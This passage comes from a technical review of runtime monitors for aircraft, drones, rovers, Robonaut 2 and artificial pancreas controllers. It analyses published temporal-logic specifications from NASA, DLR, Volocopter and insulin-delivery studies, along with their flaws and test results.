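Moosbrugger and colleagues call developing and testing every formula and network by hand a major bottleneck. Their estimates total about 30 hours for three small models and 100 hours for the experiments around them. Two of R2U2's designers were on the team, so someone new to the tool would probably need longer. Rozier notes that producing realistic requirements for a system is itself an active research topic.

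The example rules in the 2017 overview show why testing takes time. One limits the aircraft's climb to 150 feet per minute. Another requires it to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of the takeoff command, an average of 900 feet per minute, so no takeoff could satisfy both. In the earlier paper by Schumann and colleagues, the aircraft had five minutes to reach 600 feet, which fits the limit, and they warn that their numbers are only illustrations. A program that checks formulas for contradictions would not detect the conflict, because the formulas do not relate vertical speed to altitude.

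The landing rule has the opposite defect. As printed, it can never fail. After a landing command, the aircraft must touch down within 40 seconds if the radio link works, or reach a holding altitude within 20 seconds if the link is lost. The printed formula joins these two if–then statements with "or" where it needs "and". Since the link can't be both working and lost, one statement always passes because its "if" part is false. The rule therefore passes even if the aircraft flies away after the landing command.

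A clash like the one over takeoff would show up on the first flight, because the monitor would report a violation at every takeoff. The landing rule would never cause a false alarm, so anyone who judged the rules by false alarms would think it the best. Fault injection would expose its flaw if an engineer simulated an aircraft that ignores the landing command and noticed that the monitor reported no violation.

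### Copilot and requirements in structured English

NASA researchers have also tried to reduce such errors with the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) from Ames, which lets engineers write requirements in restricted English. A FRET requirement has up to six parts: when it applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, the word "shall", a time limit and the required response. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, explains its meaning in words and diagrams, and lets the user switch signals on and off to see when the requirement fails. An engineer who tried the landing rule in such a simulator would see that it never fails.

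Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, used FRET in Troupe, an Ames project to develop a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. Each rover estimates its own position from a noisy sensor. One requirement says that whenever the quality of the position reading is critical, it must return to "low" within 1 second. From there the project used two routes to a monitor:

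- *Copilot.* A program called Ogma turns the FRET requirement into input for Copilot, NASA's language for runtime monitors. Copilot compiles it to C code that runs in predictable time and a fixed amount of memory. It also produces a formal proof that the code matches the specification.
- *R2U2.* The formula from FRET goes into R2U2's temporal monitor, which runs as a separate application on the rover and reads messages that the other applications already exchange.

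Copilot has no equivalent of R2U2's Bayesian network, so it can report that a rule failed but can't rank the causes. However, it offers a stronger guarantee that its own code is correct. In 2017 Rozier and Schumann described the R2U2 implementations as research prototypes that nobody had extensively checked against the algorithms they had proved correct. Engineers can partly address this by running hardware and software versions of R2U2 side by side and comparing the results.

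Writing a requirement in structured English doesn't determine what it should require. Position quality can be critical, low or good. If "low" excludes "good", a jump from critical straight to good would break the rule even though the quality had improved. R2U2 also checked the rover only once a second, so it evaluated a one-second limit from two readings.

In Troupe, the monitors send their results to a ground station, which uses them to keep the rover's safety case up to date. The designers initially estimated that their safeguards would catch 99 percent of large position errors. The ground station can count the errors the monitors detect, which shows whether such errors are more common than expected. That count can't confirm the 99 percent estimate, because it leaves out undetected errors.

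### Space systems and Robonaut 2

The team began to work on space systems in 2016. Rozier's slides on small satellites, *R2U2*, use the crash of the European Mars lander Schiaparelli as motivation. The lander's navigation system calculated a negative altitude while the craft was still more than 2 miles up, and released the parachute too early. The slides propose simple checks, such as that altitude can't be negative and can't fall from 2 miles to below zero in one step. Rozier proposed these checks after the crash, and the lander did not have them.

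*Embedding runtime verification post-deployment for real-time health management of safety-critical systems* describes a project that began with a fault in Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot already in use on the International Space Station. When readings from a joint might be inaccurate, the robot's safety system stopped the joint until an operator on the ground found the cause. This took up operators' scarce time and left the robot in the astronauts' way. The original safety system could detect the symptom but couldn't tell the possible causes apart, much as with the Swift's magnetometer.

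Robonaut 2 was already built, so R2U2 had to fit into the unused part of the FPGA that controlled the robot's knee joint. The developers redesigned R2U2's algorithms to need less space and wrote formulas to distinguish the joint's known faults. Once deployed on the robot, the monitor identified the faults in real time, triggered the matching response and raised no false alarms. This is the only R2U2 trial described here in which the monitor's verdict led to an action on the machine.

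## German research drones and Volocopter aircraft: from log files to test flights

A group in Germany monitored unmanned aircraft with the stream-based language Lola and its successor RTLola, while NASA's engineers used logics related to MTL. The German group began with recorded flights of ARTIS, a fleet of unmanned helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) uses for research. By 2024 they had run a monitor during a test flight of a cargo drone from Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric aircraft with many rotors.

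### Averages, counts and memory limits

An RTLola specification is a list of equations. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, an account of the Volocopter project, introduce the language with a short example. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
input altitude
output average @1Hz := altitude.aggregate(over: 60s, using: avg)
trigger average > 300
```

Once a second, line 2 averages the altimeter readings from the last 60 seconds. Line 3 raises an alarm when that average exceeds 300.

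If a drone cruising at 290 jumps to 350, the average passes 300 after 10 seconds, whereas the rule "altitude is always at most 300" would fail at once. A 5-second jump raises the average only to 295 and causes no alarm. If the drone spends several minutes at 350 and then drops back to 290, the alarm lasts another 50 seconds. An engineer could approximate the averaging rule in STL by forbidding more than 10 seconds in a row above 300. But a drone that kept alternating between 9 seconds at 350 and 1 second at 290 would satisfy that version even though its average altitude was 344.

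Basic STL has no operator for counting either. One ARTIS rule triggers a warning of unreliable GPS if more than 12 readings within 5 seconds came from fewer than 9 satellites. STL can require that every reading in a window be good, or that at least one be good, but not that at most 12 be bad. The engineers also wanted the monitor to follow a state machine, which lists modes such as take-off and landing and the rules for moving between them, and to record how long the aircraft spent in each mode. Ordinary software could compute all this and pass the results to an STL monitor, but then the hardest part of the rule would be outside the formal specification.

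RTLola rejects some rules that MTL can express, so that its tools can calculate before a flight how much memory the monitor will need. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) gives the example that every request must get a grant within one second. A monitor for this rule has to store the arrival time of each open request, and nobody knows in advance how many requests will arrive in a second, so its memory use grows with the number of events.

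Engineers have to approximate the rule that a barometer delivers 9 to 11 readings a second. An RTLola monitor checks it by counting the readings once a second, at fixed moments. If the barometer sends 3, 7, 7 and 3 readings in the four half-seconds after one of these moments, the next two counts are both 10 and the check passes, even though the middle two half-seconds make up a full second with 14 readings.

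### Interviews and log files at the German Aerospace Center

The first study was a collaboration of about a year between DLR and Saarland University, published in 2017. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, interviewed the engineer responsible for each component, wrote the specifications together with them, and debugged the specifications on logs of known test runs. Three of these show the range:

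- *Sensor data.* The monitor compares the distance between two successive GPS positions with the distance the aircraft could have covered at its measured speed. If the GPS distance is more than 1 meter longer, it reports a jump. At 20 meters per second and 50 readings a second, the aircraft moves 0.4 meters between readings, so a step of more than 1.4 meters raises the alarm. A GPS position that freezes while the aircraft flies on does not, because the difference is then negative.
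- *Flight phases.* The monitor marks any stretch in which the speed has stayed within a narrow range for 150 readings, or 3 seconds. Engineers could compare these stretches with the commands to hover or fly to a point.
- *Missions.* The monitor follows the mission software through its 17 states, writes out the sequence in readable form, and checks that a landing takes no longer than 20 seconds.

Lola was not expressive enough for this work at first, so the team added floating-point arithmetic and trigonometric functions to calculate GPS distances, and a "switch" statement for state machines. A new operator lets rules refer to a fixed point in the recording, such as the first reading, to compute the time since the start. Engineers can now request a message only the first time a condition holds, or only when it changes, because at 50 readings a second an ordinary low-fuel trigger would print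 3,000 messages a minute. They can now also copy the interesting parts of a log into a new file and analyze that file separately.

Adolf and colleagues report that developers found it easy to build complex streams from simpler ones and liked the resemblance to synchronous programming, a style that control engineers already use. The monitor processed recordings of up to 15 minutes within seconds, using less than 1.5 megabytes of memory. The team could also run it over a whole set of logs to find limits and thresholds for the system, a method similar to but simpler than Toyota's requirement mining.

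They called developing such specifications "extremely difficult and expensive", but considered the benefits for debugging, testing and documentation immense. They do not report how many hours the work took or saved.

The printed specifications suggest where some of the difficulty lies. The fuel rule computes the share of fuel already used, but its warnings, from "below half capacity" to an urgent call to refill, appear when that number is low, so all of them would come at the first reading. Each prints only once, so the monitor would then stay silent as the tank ran empty. The landing rule's stopwatch reads zero throughout the landing, so it can never exceed 20 seconds. These errors may be in the printed listings and not in the code that ran, but the landing rule as printed fails in the same undetectable way as R2U2's did.

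### Three monitors on the flight computer

DLR next ran the monitors live on a hardware-in-the-loop bench. The monitors shared the flight computer's processor and memory with the control software, so the main worry was that they would slow it down. With all three monitors running, the control software kept its rate of 50.0 cycles a second. When the team made the monitors process 100 readings in one burst, the measured rates shifted to between 50.1 and 50.3.

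These averages would barely change if a single cycle came late. In a ten-minute flight of 30,000 cycles, one cycle that came 100 milliseconds late would lower the rate from 50.00 to 49.99 cycles per second, which rounds to 50.0. The worst delay matters for control software, but the study doesn't report it.

### A separate chip and 149 alarms

In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues compiled RTLola specifications into circuits on a separate chip, an FPGA, for superARTIS, DLR's 85-kilogram helicopter. The monitor received its data from the aircraft's logger, which had spare capacity. It used at most 2.1 watts, less than a small hobby computer uses under load. The three specifications together would have needed more lookup tables than the chip has.

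The team tested the monitor on two recordings of sensor data. They replayed the recordings at their original speed to a computer identical to the one on the aircraft, so that the monitor received its input as it would in flight.

In the first, the helicopter flew a reconnaissance mission inside a geofence, a polygon that marks the permitted area. The monitor detected all 12 crossings of the boundary. The team suggests that a flawed position estimate may have caused the crossings. A monitor that reads the estimated position can report crossings that never happened, and it will miss real ones if the estimate stays inside the geofence.

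The fence rule as printed would also raise no alarm if an aircraft left the area while flying exactly east or west. The rule treats the aircraft's latest step as a line on which longitude depends on latitude, so a crossing cannot set off the trigger if latitude has not changed. A fuller version of the specification may handle this case.

The second recording came from an aircraft pushed by hand across an enclosed backyard, where reflected signals distorted its GPS speed by up to 1.5 meters per second. The monitor reported 113 violations from the GPS readings alone and another 36 because GPS disagreed with the inertial unit. Baumeister and colleagues attribute them to erratic GPS data, so most were probably real sensor errors rather than false alarms. Many had the same cause, such as too few satellites, so an engineer would have had to sort through a long list of alarms to find a few underlying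 problems. The researchers don't give the recording's length, so the alarm rate is unknown.

The comparison between GPS and the inertial unit can raise a false alarm even when GPS is accurate. The version in the main text integrates acceleration twice to get a position and allows it to differ from GPS by 0.5 meters. If the accelerometer reads just 0.01 m/s² too high, the computed position is off by 0.5 meters after 10 seconds and by 18 meters after a minute, so the alarm stays on. The version in the appendix compares ten-second averages, which keeps the error from building up.

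Despite the paper's title, superARTIS had not yet flown with the monitor, although the team had scheduled a flight. The team concluded that the system works reliably "even without thorough system-level testing". That is a strong conclusion to draw from replays in which the monitor could not influence anything.

### Volocopter and the aviation standards

In the Volocopter project, the same university and DLR researchers worked with a company that had to certify its aircraft. The German government's aviation research program paid for part of the project. Volocopter aimed for the safety level of airliners, one failure per billion flight hours. No test program can demonstrate that directly, since it would take about 3 billion failure-free hours to support the figure at 95 percent confidence. Manufacturers instead have to show that they developed the aircraft in a disciplined way.

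The main standard for this is ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE. It asks developers to trace each design decision to a requirement and to verify each component in steps, in surroundings that come closer and closer to real operation. The monitor is itself a safety-critical component, so it had to take the same steps:

1. Log analysis, in which the team ran the monitor on recordings that satisfy or violate the specification.
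2. Simulation in software, where delays and the order of messages begin to matter.
3. A hardware-in-the-loop bench, using simulated data or replayed flights.
4. Flight tests on the VoloDrone, an uncrewed cargo drone with 18 rotors that can carry 200 kilograms for 40 kilometers.

The team used log analysis to test all the specifications and correct the requirements before connecting the monitors to anything else. Not every monitor was used in a test flight.

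| Monitor | What it checks | Origin of the rule | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight phases | Whether the drone is always in a recognizable phase | Debugging of automated flights | All four steps, including a test flight |
| Remote control | Whether a supplier's control computers meet their requirements | Volocopter's order to the supplier | Logs and at least one further step |
| System checks | Battery level, voltage drops, sensor disagreement before flight, acceleration limits | Unpublished, because it reveals details of the aircraft | Logs and at least one further step |
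| Geofence | Whether the drone stays in its permitted area, and when it might leave | Risk assessment for the flight permit | Logs, then the remote pilot's ground station |
| Position broadcasts | Whether reports from other aircraft are genuine | Standard of the aviation body RTCA | Logs and at least one further step |

### How the Volocopter rules work

The monitor works out the flight phase by combining true-or-false flags, such as "the rotors are on". The flags come from sensors that report at different rates, so some may be out of date. At take-off, for example, the rotors may already have sped up while the last altitude reading still puts the drone on the ground, and then no phase fits. The team solved this by computing, once a second, the share of the last second for which each flag was true, and comparing it with a threshold. This can delay detection. If the threshold is one half and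 the rotors start 0.7 seconds after a check, the flag has been true for only 30 percent of the second at the next check, so the monitor recognizes the change one check later, 1.3 seconds after it happened. During log analysis, the monitor marked stretches where it found no clear phase, so engineers knew to look there first.

The VoloDrone receives commands through several remote-control computers from an outside supplier. If a computer loses its connection to the main controller, it must switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds. In RTLola, a lost connection creates a new stream that works like a timer. The stream closes if the computer switches or if both controllers are disconnected. If the stream still exists after 200 milliseconds, the monitor reports a violation. MTL could also express this rule, which resembles the rule that a request must get a grant in time. The monitor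 can check it in constant memory because it needs only one timer at a time.

Another rule requires the number on each log message to be one higher than the last. The first message has no predecessor, so the rule uses −1 as the previous number, which means the count has to start at 0. A monitor that began reading in mid-flight would raise a false alarm at its first message.

This monitor was more useful for purchasing than in flight, because Volocopter could run the supplier's product through its test cases and give the output to the aviation authority as evidence for certification.

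*Geofence.* European drone rules call for something like a monitor. A drone operation with some risk to others falls into the "specific category" and needs an authorization from the national authority. EASA (2021), the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes one route to authorization, in which the agency first verifies the drone's design for a particular use. Volocopter's VC200-2 received the first certificate for such a verification. The operator's risk assessment must define the volume in which the drone will fly and a surrounding volume for maneuvers if something goes wrong. It must also provide a check during the flight that the drone stays inside.

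The Volocopter team reused the fence rule from the earlier DLR work and added a prediction. For each side of the polygon, the monitor computes the shortest distance to the drone and estimates the time until a breach. A drone 200 meters from the fence and heading straight for it at 20 meters per second has 10 seconds. The warning gives the remote pilot time to act before the breach. A good estimate must account for heading, because a drone flying parallel to a nearby fence isn't about to cross it, but Baumeister and colleagues don't explain how theirs handles this.

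Many aircraft continuously broadcast their positions by radio in a system called ADS-B, and a drone out of its pilot's sight can use these broadcasts to avoid collisions. An attacker could broadcast positions for aircraft that don't exist. The RTCA standard therefore requires a second source, usually active surveillance, in which the drone's own equipment interrogates nearby aircraft. The monitor uses this second source to test whether some or all of the broadcast data is compromised. The two sensors report at different rates, but the standard fixes both, so the monitor checks that each sensor keeps to its rate and then compares the latest values without averaging.

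### Separating the rules from the wiring

Baumeister and colleagues report as their main finding that the specification needs to be separate from its connection to the system. Each test environment supplied data differently. Log analysis read tables from text files, while the test flight used a custom protocol over a network. Volocopter, a startup, also changed its hardware and software often. If every change had meant editing the monitor, the team would have had to validate it again each time.

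The monitor has a fixed core, which RTLola generates from the specification, and a layer on either side of it. One layer fetches incoming data and translates them into the core's input streams. The other translates verdicts into the form the surrounding system needs, such as a message on the pilot's screen. At start-up, the software checks that every input stream in the specification has a matching field in the data. Engineers who don't know RTLola can connect a new data source by declaring its fields, and the tool writes the translation code. Earlier trials, including those of R2U2 and the Copilot language, had mostly fitted a monitor to one setting.

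The start-up check catches a missing signal, which is a common mistake, but a matching field can still hold the wrong quantity. If a new altimeter reported feet instead of meters, a drone at 100 meters would appear to be at 328, and the example rule with its limit of 300 would fire.

The team's claim that the specification stays stable is partly a description and partly a constraint they set themselves. They write that the specification must not change after log analysis, because otherwise nobody can rely on the earlier check of its correctness. But they also write that most timing behavior becomes visible only in simulation, which comes later. At General Motors, bench tests went well, but road logs then showed that the rules were too strict. A rule that failed that way at Volocopter would have had to go back to the first step. The team reports no such case in the paper, so either the log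 analysis caught the bad rules or the later tests were too few to expose them.

### Missing alarm counts

The account of the Volocopter project doesn't report the number of flight hours, violations in any environment or false alarms, or whether a monitor found a fault that engineers then repaired. It describes one final test flight, during which the monitor sent its verdicts to the pilot's ground station, but nothing on the drone reacted to them. Baumeister and colleagues present automatic responses as the next thing to develop.

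The project is therefore strong evidence that a company can carry formal monitors through an aviation development process, but weak evidence of how they perform in routine use, such as how often a remote pilot would get a fence warning when nothing is wrong. The team published most of the specifications with arbitrary constants in place of sensitive values, so outsiders can study the rules but can't reproduce the thresholds that determine how often they fire.

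It is also hard to judge how well the people who used the monitors accepted them. Volocopter engineers co-wrote the paper, and flight engineers helped to write the rules. The paper reports no survey of users and no figure for how long a specification took to write.

### Volocopter and RTLola after 2024

Volocopter filed for insolvency on December 26, 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In March 2025 the Chinese group Wanfeng bought it for €10 million and placed it under its Austrian subsidiary Diamond Aircraft. According to eVTOL News' *Volocopter VoloDrone (prototype)*, the company had nearly 500 employees before the insolvency, and Diamond planned to keep 160 to 185.

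The new owner concentrated on passenger aircraft. In April, Volocopter (2026) announced the VoloXPro, a two-seat ultralight that it planned to have certified in Germany by the end of the year. Work continued on the larger VoloCity air taxi, which shares components with the VoloXPro. Volocopter hoped to certify the VoloCity in 2026 too, but AIN (2026) reported in January that this could slip to 2027. Volocopter's announcement doesn't mention the VoloDrone, which eVTOL News still lists as a prototype. It doesn't mention runtime monitors either, and nothing published shows that Volocopter kept using them after the project or ties them to either passenger aircraft.

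Researchers have continued to teach and extend RTLola. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by the Volocopter grant, teaches the language through a simplified version of the collision-avoidance problem, in which the drone must react if another aircraft is close and has been approaching for five seconds. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) and two papers from 2026 extend the language. DLR has since turned to checks on learned components, which a later section describes.

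The tutorial's first version warns if the drone is near an obstacle and the distance between them is the same as before or smaller, so a drone hovering beside a tree would set off the alarm continuously. The same example in *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) differs by a single symbol. It counts only a strictly smaller distance, so the hovering drone raises no alarm.

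## Insulin delivery: monitors for the artificial pancreas

In people with type 1 diabetes, the pancreas can't make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas supplies it using three parts: a sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes, a control algorithm that calculates a dose, and a pump that delivers it. The pump gives a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, mostly for meals.

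Designs differ in how much they leave to the patient. Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues describe the planned stages in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* (2015). The simplest device shuts off the pump when glucose is already low, and the next shuts it off when it predicts low glucose. Later devices also add insulin when glucose is high, and the final ones take over the meal boluses as well.

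Doctors want blood glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). Too much insulin pushes it below 70, which can cause seizures, coma or death. Too little leaves it above 180, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys, heart and blood vessels. Above 300, there is also a short-term danger of ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood.

The body responds slowly to either mistake. Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, estimate that insulin starts to act 20 minutes after the dose and peaks at about 90 minutes. The effect lasts four to six hours. Suppose glucose is at 100 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. A monitor with the rule "glucose is always at least 70" raises its alarm half an hour later. By then, insulin delivered an hour earlier still hasn't reached its peak, and switching off the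 pump doesn't remove it. Most devices can't raise glucose, so the patient has to eat something or take glucagon, a hormone that counteracts insulin.

A useful monitor therefore has to detect a bad dose before its effect shows up in the glucose readings. Researchers have used temporal logic both to search simulated nights for dangerous behavior before a device reaches patients and to check each command before it reaches the pump.

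### A simulated night with a published controller design

Cameron and colleagues tested a controller they modeled on published designs. Every 5 minutes, the controller computes a dose from how far glucose is from a target of 100, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing, then subtracts an allowance for insulin that is still active. The simulated patient is a set of equations with ten variables from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts as an alternative to animal testing.

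Each simulation ran from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. S-TaLiRo, the falsification tool that Toyota's engineers also used, could vary nearly 130 values: the size and time of dinner and a snack, the boluses for them, and the sensor error at each reading, which could be up to 20 mg/dL in either direction. The team wrote six requirements in MTL.

| Requirement during the night | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Glucose never falls below 70 | Not violated; lowest value about 75 |
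| Glucose never exceeds 350 | Violated; highest value 472 |
| The controller gives no insulin while glucose is at or below 90 | Violated |
| Glucose is at most 200 around wake-up time | Not violated; highest value 180 |
| Glucose never stays at or above 240 for 3 hours | Violated |
| Glucose never stays at or below 70 for 2.5 hours | Not violated |

The most worrying violation is insulin given at a glucose level of 90 or below, because insulin makes low glucose more dangerous. Sensor error could explain it. If the true level is 90 and the sensor reads 20 too high, the controller receives a reading of 110, which is above its target.

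The other results depend heavily on the simulated patient's dinner bolus, which was at most 0.01 units of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, or 1.5 units for a 150-gram dinner. The later study by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used 0.05 to 0.2 units per gram, or 7.5 to 30 units for the same meal. The smaller figure may be a misprint. If it isn't, the simulated patient took almost no insulin for dinner, which made very high glucose easy to find and low glucose hard to find. In that case, the search's failure to find violations of the two low-glucose requirements is weak evidence of safety. Cameron and colleagues present the controller only as an illustration and say that tuning it for each patient would improve the results.

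### Control software from a clinical trial

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, including all four members of the earlier team, then tested the software of a real device, an overnight glucose controller that was in phase II clinical trials. They connected its roughly 900 lines of code, unchanged, to the same kind of simulated patient, rather than modeling the controller from a description.

The controller predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy readings. It shuts off the pump if the prediction is 80 or lower, up to a limit on total shut-off time, and adds insulin if the prediction is 150 or higher. The printed summary of the rules also allows the pump to restart when the prediction is 70 or higher, so a prediction of 75 satisfies both the shut-off rule and the restart rule. The full code may resolve this overlap.

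The team asked ten questions about the controller, each of which S-TaLiRo tried to answer with an example.

| Can this happen? | Result |
|---|---|
| Basal insulin resumes while glucose is at or below 70, although the pump could stay off longer | Yes |
| The controller adds extra insulin while glucose is at or below 80 | Not found; the closest case was at about 90 |
| The controller adds extra insulin, then shuts off the pump within 30 minutes | Yes |
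| The pump is off for less than 70% of the time spent in low glucose | Yes |
| The pump shuts off while glucose is at or above 300 | Yes, at about 400, for 5 minutes |
| Glucose is above 180 for more than 70% of the night | Yes, about 95% |
| Glucose is above 300 for more than 3 hours | Yes |
| Glucose goes low with the controller on but stays above 80 with it off | Yes |
| Glucose exceeds 300 with the controller on but stays below 180 with it off | Not found |
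| Time in the target range with the controller on is less than 70% of the time with it off | Yes |

The last three questions compare the same night with and without the controller. A clinical trial can't do this, because no patient can repeat a night with the same meals and starting condition.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that sensor error was the most important cause of the violations. Their simulation let the error take any value from −20 to +20 at each reading. Successive errors of −20 and +20 make steady glucose appear to rise by 40 in 5 minutes, and a straight line through those readings would predict a rise of 240 over the next half hour. The filter only partly dampens such jumps. In one example, a brief error made the controller add insulin just before glucose fell too low.

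They proposed either adjusting the filter to react less to noise or requiring the patient's glucose to reach a minimum level before the pump resumes or adds insulin. They made neither change because they first wanted to estimate how likely each violation was, which their method could not do. Real sensor errors may rarely form the patterns that the search found. The patient model also left out the hormones that the body uses to counter low glucose, which makes the model less reliable at the levels that matter most.

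The violations therefore show what the software can do under bad conditions, but not how often patients would meet those conditions. In one of the patient trials, 45 patients used an earlier version of the system over 42 nights and spent more time in the target range. This is evidence that the treatment works on average, but the rare failures that the search looked for may not have occurred during the trial.

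Robustness helped less than usual in this study, where plain random search worked better than simulated annealing, a method that uses robustness to choose the next input. The team used robustness mainly to rank the violations and to find near misses, such as the extra insulin at about 90.

### Checking each dose against the patient's state

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, moved the check into the running device. Their monitor sits between the controller and the pump and receives only the sensor readings and the pump commands. It checks whether a command is unsafe given the patient's glucose level, the insulin still active in the body, and whether each is rising or falling.

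The monitor has twelve STL rules. The first is:

always ((glucose > target and rising) and (active insulin < β and falling) → not "decrease insulin")

β is a threshold that differs between patients. Suppose that it is 2.0 units and the target is 120. Glucose has just risen from 146 to 150, and active insulin has fallen from 1.4 units to 1.3. The controller now orders a lower dose. All the conditions hold, so the command violates the rule, and the monitor can replace it before the pump acts. A rule that glucose must stay below 180 would not fail for another 38 minutes or so at this rate. If the patient had 2.5 units of active insulin instead of 1.3, the first rule would allow the lower dose, because the insulin already in the body may be enough.

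Because the rule has no "eventually", the monitor has its verdict as soon as the controller issues the command.

Clinicians can help write the form of such a rule, but they can't supply β for each patient. Zhou and colleagues learned it from simulated runs in which they had injected a fault and glucose had become dangerous. Suppose three unsafe dose reductions happened with 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9 units of active insulin. β has to be at least 1.9 to flag all three. A β of 5 would also flag them, along with many harmless reductions, so the learning program looks for a value slightly above 1.9. The penalty is 1.60 for a threshold 1 unit too low, 0.49 for one 1 unit too high and 2.05 for one 3 units too high. This method fits its rules to the dangerous runs, whereas Toyota's requirement mining fitted its templates to everything the model did.

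Three of the rules apply only when active insulin is exactly constant. Data from a real pump would almost never meet that condition, so a working version needs a tolerance, which the printed rules don't include.

### How the experiment worked

Zhou and colleagues tested two controllers in simulation. OpenAPS, open-source software that some patients use, ran with the Glucosym simulator, whose ten patient models come from data on ten real adults. Basal-Bolus, a simpler controller, ran with ten virtual patients from the UVA-Padova simulator, which the FDA accepts for testing before clinical trials.

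Each run simulated about 12 hours, starting from one of seven glucose levels, with no meals and no exercise, as if the patient had gone to bed after dinner. In every run, one temporary fault in the controller set a value to zero, froze it, pushed it to its maximum or minimum, or added or subtracted an error. Each patient had 882 runs, for 17,640 in all. The team used three quarters of the data to learn the thresholds and the rest to test them, rotating until every run had been used for testing.

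They called a period dangerous if a risk score based on glucose was high and still rising. By their formula, an hour at a steady level below about 77 or above about 187 gives a high score. Without a monitor, 33.9 percent of the OpenAPS runs became dangerous. The share ranged from 6.7 percent for one simulated patient to 92.4 percent for another, which supports learning separate thresholds for each patient. In 7.1 percent of the dangerous runs, the danger came before the fault, so the fault can't have caused it.

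### Detection scores

The comparison included six other monitors. One applied general medical guidelines written as temporal logic rules: glucose between 70 and 180, limited change between readings, and a return from extreme values within 25 minutes. Another predicted the next glucose value from a model of the patient. A third used the twelve rules without learned thresholds. The remaining three were learned classifiers: a decision tree and two kinds of neural network. In the table, a false positive is an alert not followed by danger within a set time, and a false negative is a danger with no alert in the set time before it. Both are given as percentages of individual checks, which the monitor made every 5 minutes.

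| Monitor | OpenAPS: false positives | OpenAPS: false negatives | Basal-Bolus: false positives | Basal-Bolus: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules, learned thresholds | 1% or less | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |
| Twelve rules, no learned thresholds | 1% | 21% | 5% | under 1% |
| Medical guidelines | 2% | 32% | 99% | 0% |
| Patient model | 2% | 33% | 1% | under 1% |
| Decision tree | 8% | under 1% | 20% | under 1% |
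| Simple neural network | 5% | 3% | 1% | 45% |
| Neural network with memory | 4% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

With OpenAPS, the learned thresholds cut the share of dangers missed from 21 percent to under 1 percent. With Basal-Bolus, the patient model did almost as well as the learned rules, so their advantage depends on the controller and the simulator.

The guideline monitor's 99 percent figure shows how badly fixed limits can fit a new setting. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the figure, but one possible cause is the rule that limits rises in glucose to less than 3 mg/dL between readings. The UVA-Padova simulator adds sensor noise, and small random jumps would break this rule all night.

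Even a 1 percent false-positive rate per check can mean one or two wrong alerts over a night-long run of 150 checks. Zhou and colleagues also scored whole runs, splitting each at the moment of the fault. By that measure, the learned rules had a false-positive rate of 12 percent with OpenAPS and 10 percent with Basal-Bolus, compared with 24 and 17 percent for the better neural network. The decision tree raised a false alarm in 56 percent of the harmless OpenAPS runs and 99.7 percent of the harmless Basal-Bolus runs, too many for practical use.

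### Warning time and correcting the dose

The learned rules gave about two hours' warning on average, at least 1.6 hours more than the guidelines or the patient model. The learned classifiers gave about 40 minutes more warning than the learned rules, but less consistently.

The team then let four of the monitors adjust insulin delivery. A monitor stopped the insulin if it predicted low glucose and triggered a fixed maximum dose if it predicted high glucose.

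| Monitor | Dangers prevented | New dangers caused by false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules, learned thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Simple neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Patient model | 4.3% | 123 |

The decision tree gave the longest warning but did worse than the rules because it also changed doses that were fine. A false alarm does more harm here than in a recorded test drive, because an unnecessary maximum dose can cause low glucose.

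Even the best monitor failed to prevent almost half of hazards. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the pump, which can add insulin but can't remove it. The fixed correction was also crude, and they chose it only to compare the monitors fairly.

### What the monitor assumes

The strongest objection to these results is that Zhou and colleagues assumed the sensor's readings were correct or that another system had already removed the errors. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that sensor error caused most of the trouble in a controller already in trials. A monitor that uses the same sensor as the controller would get the same wrong readings. If the sensor reads 110 when the true level is 70, the monitor doesn't apply its rules for low glucose and allows a dose that it should stop.

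The second weakness is the lack of meals. Meals disturb glucose more than any other ordinary event, so a monitor tested only on sleeping patients may raise many alarms after breakfast.

The thresholds are also hard to transfer. When Zhou and colleagues tested three OpenAPS patients, the false negative rate was 0 to 2 percent with personal thresholds and 21 to 28 percent with thresholds learned from other patients. Each new user would thus need their own thresholds, but the method learns them from dangerous runs, and no doctor would inject faults into a pump that a patient is wearing. Zhou and colleagues suggest collecting several days of data from the patient or from a simulation. With thresholds learned from fault-free data alone, the monitor did worse and gave no alert in 9 percent of the dangerous runs. The manufacturer would therefore have to build an accurate simulation of each patient.

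### Rules inside a neural network

With *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the crude correction. One neural network predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, and another predicts it two hours ahead. If either prediction falls outside the range from 70 to 180, a planning program looks for a smooth path back to the target, and a third network calculates the doses that would follow it.

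The STL rules now specify what the device should do. For example, it must increase insulin within a set time if glucose is high and rising while active insulin is low and falling. During training, the third network receives a penalty whenever its dose breaks one of these rules, but this doesn't guarantee that it will obey them later. The team notes that the same rules could also be used to check the network's output while the device runs.

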